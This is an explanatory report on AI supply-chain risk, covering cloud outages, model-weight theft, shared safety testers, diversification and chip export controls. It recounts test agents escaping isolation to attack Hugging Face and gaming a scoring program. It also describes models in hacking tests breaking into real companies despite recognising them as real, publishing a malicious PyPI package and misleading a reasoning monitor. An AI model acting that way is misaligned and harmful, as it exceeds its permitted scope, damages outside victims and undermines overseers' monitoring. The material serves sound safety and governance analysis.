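The Amazon outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the internet address of one database service, DynamoDB.

Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS uses two kinds of program to maintain DynamoDB's DNS entries. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines each name should lead to, and Enactors apply it. For reliability, AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres.

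Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry for the region, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor then deleted the old plan. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the automatic system could not repair it. The spare Enactors were supposed to prevent failures, but this failure happened because two of them worked on the same entry at once.

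Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread to the service that rents out virtual computers. AWS keeps a short-term claim, called a lease, on each physical server, and many leases had lapsed because AWS needs DynamoDB to renew them. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that requests timed out before the system could finish them, and it kept adding more to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers did not clear the problem until 5:28 a.m.

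New virtual computers then started without working network connections because another system had a backlog. This caused errors in the health checks on load balancers, the systems that spread traffic across machines, and the checks began taking healthy equipment out of service. Engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., though some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until early the next morning.

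Some of the problems reached other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers who used certain kinds of login got errors when signing in to AWS's control panel outside Virginia. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one type of login, because a defect made the service rely on a system in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that held account details returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

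AWS later disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, so other regions had presumably been running the same software. A developer with one copy of its system in Virginia and another in Ireland would probably have stayed online that night, but the same rare fault could have occurred in Ireland on another day. The report prompted engineers to debate whether to run systems in several regions or leave public clouds altogether, according to InfoQ (2025).

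AWS did not name any AI services in its account of the outage, but Perplexity, an AI search company, said at the time that the outage had taken its service down. The effect on other developers would have depended on how they had built their systems. Virtual computers that were already running stayed up, so a model on them could keep running if it did not need DynamoDB or another failed service. But developers could not reliably start new ones for about 14 hours.

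That difference could have left a model running unmonitored, as in the example at the start, if its monitor relied on Lambda, an AWS service that runs code on request and returned errors during the outage. Nobody has reported such a case, so the outage appears only to have interrupted service.

Physical attacks can also stop a region. In March 2026, AWS confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. AWS spreads each region over separate sites so that one fire or flood cannot stop all of them. But the strikes impaired two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates at once, and AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere. As far as anyone has reported, these attacks also only interrupted service.

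### Who could steal model weights from a cloud?

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a thief can take them without interrupting anything, and the developer may not notice. The thief might be one of the developer's employees, someone at the cloud provider who administers the machines, or an outsider who has taken over one of their accounts. This risk applies mainly to closed models, since anyone can download an open one.

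Selling a model through a cloud creates more copies to guard. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, Amazon copies each developer's model into one account per region, run by Amazon's own staff. The developer has no access to these accounts. This keeps customers' requests private from the developer, but the developer must rely on Amazon to protect the copies.

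A single lapse at a cloud provider can expose many customers' accounts. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign proofs of a user's identity. They used it to forge such proofs and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The hackers took email, but a forged login to a storage system could expose anything the real user could open, including any model weights.

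The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels by the attacks that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Resources RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
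| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends that developers keep model weights on a few guarded systems, give fewer people access, and protect the weights even while a chip is using them. It also recommends hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. A developer that rents its computers can't do all of this alone, because the provider controls the buildings, the hardware and the staff who maintain them.

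Limiting how fast data can leave a system also helps. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second, giving the developer a much better chance of noticing.

Developers mostly publish their security goals rather than how well they have met them. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data. It aims to stop criminal groups and corporate spies but not state hackers or sophisticated insiders, which puts it around RAND's level 2 or 3. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Google's safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4 depending on what a model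 can do, with level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. No leading developer appears to have published an outside audit that assigns it a RAND level.

There is no public case of someone stealing a leading closed model from a cloud. Known incidents are smaller, but they show the risk from insiders. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an older Mistral model that the customer had received for early access. Two years later, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, which he had copied to a personal account while working at the company. The case did not concern model weights, but an employee with access to weights might try the same thing.

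### Hugging Face and other shared software

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and it maintains Transformers, a free software library that many developers use to load and train models. A single project might use Hugging Face for its starting model, its training data and its code. Some programs download a model from the site each time they start, so an outage can stop them from restarting. A developer can avoid this cheaply by keeping its own copies.

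Keeping a copy of a model does not help if the original was already corrupt. In 2023, the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face access tokens, which act like passwords, that users had accidentally published online. Some gave control over well-known collections of models, including Meta's Llama 2. A thief could have replaced a model with a harmful version, which people would then have downloaded from the model's usual page. Lasso reported the problem, and there is no sign that anyone used these tokens to alter Llama 2.

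AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents at the time, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

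This was a safety failure whatever its effect on Hugging Face's customers, because AI systems had escaped their limits and attacked another company. The fault began with a developer and damaged a supplier that its competitors also use, whereas analysts usually trace harm from supplier to developer. An attacker who could change files on Hugging Face might then harm every developer that downloaded them. To guard against that, a developer can record the hash of each model version it has tested and refuse any file that doesn't match.

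The Next Web reported that NVIDIA confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open. The purchase would give the leading designer of AI chips control of the main public collection of models. NVIDIA could favour its own chips in Hugging Face's software, which would make it harder for developers to switch to AMD or Google chips. A legal order against NVIDIA could also affect both businesses. The effect on security is less clear. NVIDIA can afford to protect the site better than Hugging Face could alone. Common ownership alone would not let a technical fault spread from one business to the other, but a shared login system could, if NVIDIA later introduced one.

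Less visible software can be just as widely shared. In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a free program that lets applications in separate compartments on one machine use its AI chips. Someone who rented one compartment could have taken control of the whole machine and reached other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. That figure probably overstates how many customers could have lost their models, because Wiz sells protection against such flaws and the danger was greatest where strangers shared a machine. NVIDIA released a fix in July 2025. On a machine that held model weights, the flaw would have threatened safety if a thief had used it to copy them.

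If a developer buys computing from three providers, all three may use this toolkit. A ranking of suppliers by spending would omit both the toolkit and LiteLLM.

### How UK regulators treat cloud and AI dependence

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can name a supplier as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regime resembles DORA, the EU law described earlier. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered local companies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that they followed the AWS outage, which had affected many financial firms.

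On 17 November 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3 processes payments on several clouds at once, so payments can continue if one fails. Banks that use it depend less on any single cloud but more on Form3.

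The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the designated companies. They can demand information, test resilience, and make and enforce rules, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks and other financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

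The oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector. Regulators can examine the parts of AWS that British banks rely on, but have no mandate to inspect the machines Anthropic uses to train its models. AI developers may still benefit when they and banks use the same component. For example, if regulators persuaded AWS to make logins in other regions independent of its Virginia region, Anthropic's engineers would benefit as much as a bank's engineers.

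The UK Treasury's first list of critical third parties does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models, but the Treasury designated them as providers of cloud and technology services. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the government designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. After the designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

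Adding them would not be enough if regulators only checked whether their services stayed online. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes rules on whether an AI system is accurate and fair from rules on whether a service can survive a disruption. A model that meets the first kind can still leave a bank helpless if the bank's only provider fails. A model's answers can also get worse while it stays available. For instance, if a bank's lending model meets a new type of customer, it may keep scoring applications on time but misjudge many of them, without setting off an outage alarm.

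Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers for weeks while the service kept running. Some replies to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. These faults mainly annoyed users, but a similar fault in a monitor could make it miss dangerous actions while still appearing to work.

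Shelby proposes that financial firms list the AI services they depend on and rank them by how important and how replaceable they are. Firms would also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before it counts as having failed, and rehearse working without it. The proposal is untested, but it would make regulators look for corrupted models as well as interruptions. It would do less about theft, because someone could copy a developer's weights from a British data centre without pushing any financial service outside its limits.

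## What happens when several developers use the same outside safety tester?

AI developers get some of their safety testing from outside suppliers, and several developers can depend on the same one. These testers give a model tasks or scenarios and study its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some tests measure what a model can do, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs or whether to postpone its release.

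If a tester overlooks a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. A tester can also lose control of the model during the test. This risk is greatest in tests of hacking skill, because developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

### Who tests for whom

Developers name some of their testers in system cards, which are the reports they publish with new models. Testers also name some of their clients. The list below combines these disclosures with press reports and is incomplete.

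| Tester | Speciality | Developers known to have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| METR | Long tasks done without human help | Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
| Apollo Research | Deception by models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Several, including hacking | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

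Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic. METR used unredacted internal documents to review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR takes no payment for its work, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

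Nobody publishes how many tests each organisation runs, so there is no Herfindahl-Hirschman index for safety testing. Counting the testers would also be misleading, because most of them specialise. A developer that hires all five may still have only one or two checking for any particular danger.

### How models under test broke into real companies

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well models can attack them. During its tests, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations. All four developers disclosed this between July and September 2026.

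The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but the machines they were using could reach it. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real company.

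Google's case dates from May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that in one run, Gemini tried passwords until it got into a real system. In two other runs, it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought it needed to disclose them.

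Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside service that Meta has not named. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular and promised to give a full account later. OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had broken into the website that shared the fictional company's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data.

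Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the tester whose environment was involved in all three incidents. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company because of its name. In four runs, the model attacked the company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but continued.

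In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the application as real.

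### How long discovery took

Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found the three incidents the next day, about three months after the earliest one occurred. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. In August, it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic says the same contractor built all four tests.

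Irregular notified all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google therefore knew for at least seven weeks before it confirmed its case publicly.

### What each company said about responsibility

Meta's spokesman blamed the contractor for "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also described a misconfigured test environment, but said it would review how it agrees the scope and monitoring of outside tests. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. It did not consider the model misaligned, which would mean that the model had acted against its developer's intentions.

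Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outsiders. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default and check this before each test. Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.

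Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the clash of names and says the problem came from a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. All three involved the open connection, but the shared name explains only one. Irregular also said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so.

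The computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that no outsider could check Irregular's account, which gives neither dates nor a total number of incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that none of the companies answered questions about possible legal action by the victims.

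Anthropic has since changed its view of how far its models were at fault. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, but in a later assessment it found that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins, but a more cautious model might also have avoided some of them.

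### Is Irregular worse than other testers?

There is good evidence that the incidents had a common cause. Irregular and its customers all trace them to unintended internet access, and Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. A badly chosen name therefore exposed one company to models from developers that compete with each other.

This does not show that Irregular is more careless than other testers, because it may run more tests of this kind. Suppose it ran 100,000 tests and had ten break-ins, while a smaller tester ran 5,000. At the same rate, the smaller tester would average half a break-in and have about a 61 per cent chance (*e*^(−0.5)) of having none. Having no break-ins would therefore be weak evidence that the smaller tester was more careful.

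Irregular puts its incident rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but no other tester has published a comparable figure. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as severe as the four. This seems to be only limited evidence against Irregular, because the transcripts included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, where a model had much less reason to attack anyone. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own test environments, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

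Other testers have had trouble too. In July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test and later identified 19 events in which they had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's models. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour, whereas some incidents at Irregular went undetected for months. That delay is better evidence of poor monitoring at Irregular than the number of incidents is, though its customers share the blame because they could have checked the logs too. AISI's case may also have been easier to spot, since unusual data transfers revealed it.

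To tell whether a tester has more incidents because it is careless or because it runs more tests, researchers would need each tester's number of runs, broken down by model, internet access and whether safeguards were on. They would also need the number of break-ins and a record of how thoroughly the logs had been searched. Counting test environments as well as runs would matter, because one faulty environment used thousands of times can produce many incidents from a single mistake. If Irregular's incident rate in comparable tests matched other testers' rates, the number of tests it ran would explain its record.

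METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Its findings may clarify what went wrong, but comparing testers would also require records from the other developers.

### When everyone misses the same fault

A shared test can also give the same wrong result for several models. Suppose five models have the same dangerous ability and any one test has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If the developers use five different tests with independent errors, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use one test, and its errors are the same for every model, the chance is one in ten.

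The expected number of misses is 0.5 in both cases, so sharing a test doesn't make any one developer's result less reliable. But developers who share a test are far more likely to all be wrong at once, and then none of them can learn of the mistake from a competitor's result. Errors in real tests probably fall between these two cases.

Reviewing someone else's test is a weaker check than repeating it. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results for one expensive safety test rather than do similar work themselves. OpenAI reports that the assessors recommended improvements. But if the test had failed to bring out a dangerous ability, the assessors might also have missed it, since they were working from the test's results.

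Developers also use AI models as graders, because people can't read millions of transcripts. In Anthropic's search, an initial filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If a grader has the same weaknesses as the model it grades, it may miss that model's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. A model that graded other models' answers against its own would therefore approve about 60 of every 100 wrong answers on questions it also got wrong, instead of about 33.

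The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Switching to another company's model as a grader may therefore help less than it seems. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. The 60 per cent figure also may not apply to judging whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, because the questions tested knowledge and reasoning.

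A grader can also repeat an error by accepting the claims of the model it is checking. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

### Do embedded evaluators widen the pool?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month, six technology companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

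Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic also agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its analysis but can ask it to remove some kinds of confidential information.

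On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI promised in September, because they receive only what each assessment needs.

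Outside testers' access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

The agreements bring in new evaluators, such as Accenture and Goodfire, but they also increase dependence on METR, which now has a role at both companies. If METR had a blind spot, it could affect the assessments of two leading developers at once. Google and Meta would add to this dependence if they also chose METR.

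Stricter rules on independence would shrink the pool further. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. That rule would seem to exclude Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by Anthropic for the evaluation. Anthropic has also approached Hugging Face, whose new owner, NVIDIA, supplies some of Anthropic's chips.

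The agreements do little to reduce developers' reliance on Irregular for hacking tests. Embedded evaluators mainly study a developer's training, safeguards and internal use of its models, and none of the announced agreements replaces the simulated networks that Irregular builds. But an evaluator with access to Anthropic's monitoring records might have noticed that the company was checking only a sample of transcripts from outside tests.

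## Does buying from more suppliers reduce the risk?

Hiring a second safety tester makes it less likely that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, but also gives another company access to an unreleased model. Throughout the AI supply chain, buying from more suppliers protects against interruptions but can make leaks more likely. It helps against corruption only if somebody compares what the suppliers deliver.

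### Stoppages, leaks and corrupt data

Suppose a developer uses three suppliers, and each has a 0.02 chance of failing during a year, independently of the others. If any one of them could do all the work, the developer loses the service only when all three stop at once. The chance of that is

0.02³ = 0.000008

or one in 125,000, compared with one in 50 for a single supplier.

Now suppose that each supplier holds a copy of the same secret, such as a model's weights, and has a 0.02 chance of leaking it. One leak is enough to do the harm, so the chance of harm is

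1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

which is almost three times the figure for one supplier.

For corruption, the result depends on how the developer uses the deliveries. If three labelling companies each supply a third of the data, and one poisoned batch is enough to plant a harmful behaviour, the chance is again 0.059. If all three label the same examples and the developer keeps the majority's answer, at least two companies have to be corrupt, and the chance falls to

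3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The developer then pays for every label three times.

Protection against interruptions also costs money, because the remaining suppliers need spare capacity to take over from one that stops. The last column of the table below gives the capacity a developer must pay for to withstand the loss of one of several equal suppliers.

| Suppliers | Chance that all stop | Chance that at least one leaks | Capacity needed to cover the loss of one |
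|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Not possible |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 200% of normal use |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.059 | 150% |
| 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.096 | 125% |

Without spare capacity, the developer loses an average of 2 per cent of its supply each year, however many suppliers it has. Adding suppliers only replaces rare total losses with more frequent partial ones.

### When suppliers fail together

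Suppliers are rarely independent. Suppose each still has a 0.02 chance of failing, but 0.005 of that comes from an event that hits all three at once, such as a faulty update to software they share. The chance that all three fail rises from 0.000008 to about 0.005, more than 600 times as high. A fourth supplier that used the same software would barely reduce that chance.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on leaks. With the same figures, the chance of at least one leak falls from 0.059 to 0.049, because more leaks happen together. If the suppliers always failed together, the chance that all three fail and the chance of at least one leak would both be 0.02, and buying from three companies would be as risky as buying from one.

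A developer needs to know what its suppliers have in common before it can tell how much protection another supplier would add. For example, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon are separate chip designers, but all rely on TSMC's factories.

### The case for having alternatives

The main argument for diversification is resilience. When technical problems delayed SK Hynix's newest memory in 2026, Samsung took over part of the market. Alternatives also give a buyer more bargaining power. A labelling company that could lose a contract next month has more reason to accept an inspection than a chipmaker whose customers have no other supplier.

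Diversification also protects buyers from a single supplier's decisions. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months later, in November 2026, over the alleged diversion of chips to China. NVIDIA may well have been right to act early, but a dominant supplier could cut off an innocent customer in the same way.

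Brackett notes that governments may also have to choose between the spare capacity of a global supply chain and control over a domestic one. A country that replaced several foreign suppliers with one national champion would gain control but might be less resilient. Brackett recommends American incentives for chip packaging, testing and assembly as well as fabrication, and warns that early investments could otherwise be stranded.

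### Why a few chipmakers are easier to oversee

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made an early and detailed case for overseeing AI through its chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, housed in large data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Few companies make these chips, so a government can oversee most of the supply by regulating those companies.

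The rules could also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their proposals include an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud providers and developers report very large training runs.

Some laws already use computing power as a trigger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which places extra obligations on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting ten times that much computing at about $100 million in 2024, so reaching the EU threshold would have cost roughly $10 million.

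Proposed treaties depend more directly on concentration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, the later steps up to server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If a country had hidden 1 per cent of its chips, checking 300 chips drawn at random from the factories' records would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had hidden 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 chips in a country with ten million, the chance would be only 26 per cent.

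In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated. He reasons that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than controlling its use afterwards. At a minimum, he would allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections under a future agreement.

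That condition allows some diversification. Inspectors who can monitor TSMC's factories in Taiwan could probably also monitor Intel's in the United States and Samsung's in South Korea. Resilience and oversight conflict mainly when new suppliers open in countries that would refuse inspectors, or when there are too many suppliers to inspect.

Better algorithms could weaken this form of oversight even if the chip industry stays concentrated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or about 28 in two years at the fastest. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need the largest clusters. If so, monitoring chips will show who is training the most advanced models, but it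 won't keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese substitutes

Export controls are the best test so far of how well this kind of oversight works, since the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Prosecutors have described several large smuggling schemes. In March 2026, they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in the alleged scheme, and that at least $510 million of them went to China. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager, in connection with 130 advanced servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). A California case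 involves $300 million of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

These cases show that concentration stops helping once chips reach resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a few major distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. NVIDIA and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. A government that counts chips at the factory can therefore still lose track of them two sales later.

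Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, which would have given China about 10 per cent of its computing capacity for training. Higher estimates put the share at 40 per cent.

Legal routes may matter as much as smuggling. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. The US government has also relaxed some of its restrictions. From December 2025 to May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, Head Topics reports. That is more than six times the central estimate for smuggling in all of 2024, although NVIDIA's best chips remained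 off limits.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide the information counts as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

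Shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need a licence too. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That exemption could be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

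Export controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues warned. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of companies like Huawei at only 5.3 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2025 and expects it to fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Their capacity could still grow in absolute terms. If NVIDIA's tripled over those two years, theirs would grow by about a quarter. The paper also notes that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

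Brackett concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI companies without crippling them. That fits the evidence, but smuggling only partly explains why the controls didn't have a greater effect. Rentals and approved sales also weakened the controls, and both depended on what the US government chose to allow.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location checks are meant to find chips after a reseller has moved them. In the most developed method, a trusted computer sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key, as in attestation. The computer times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.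 Replies to several computers narrow the area.

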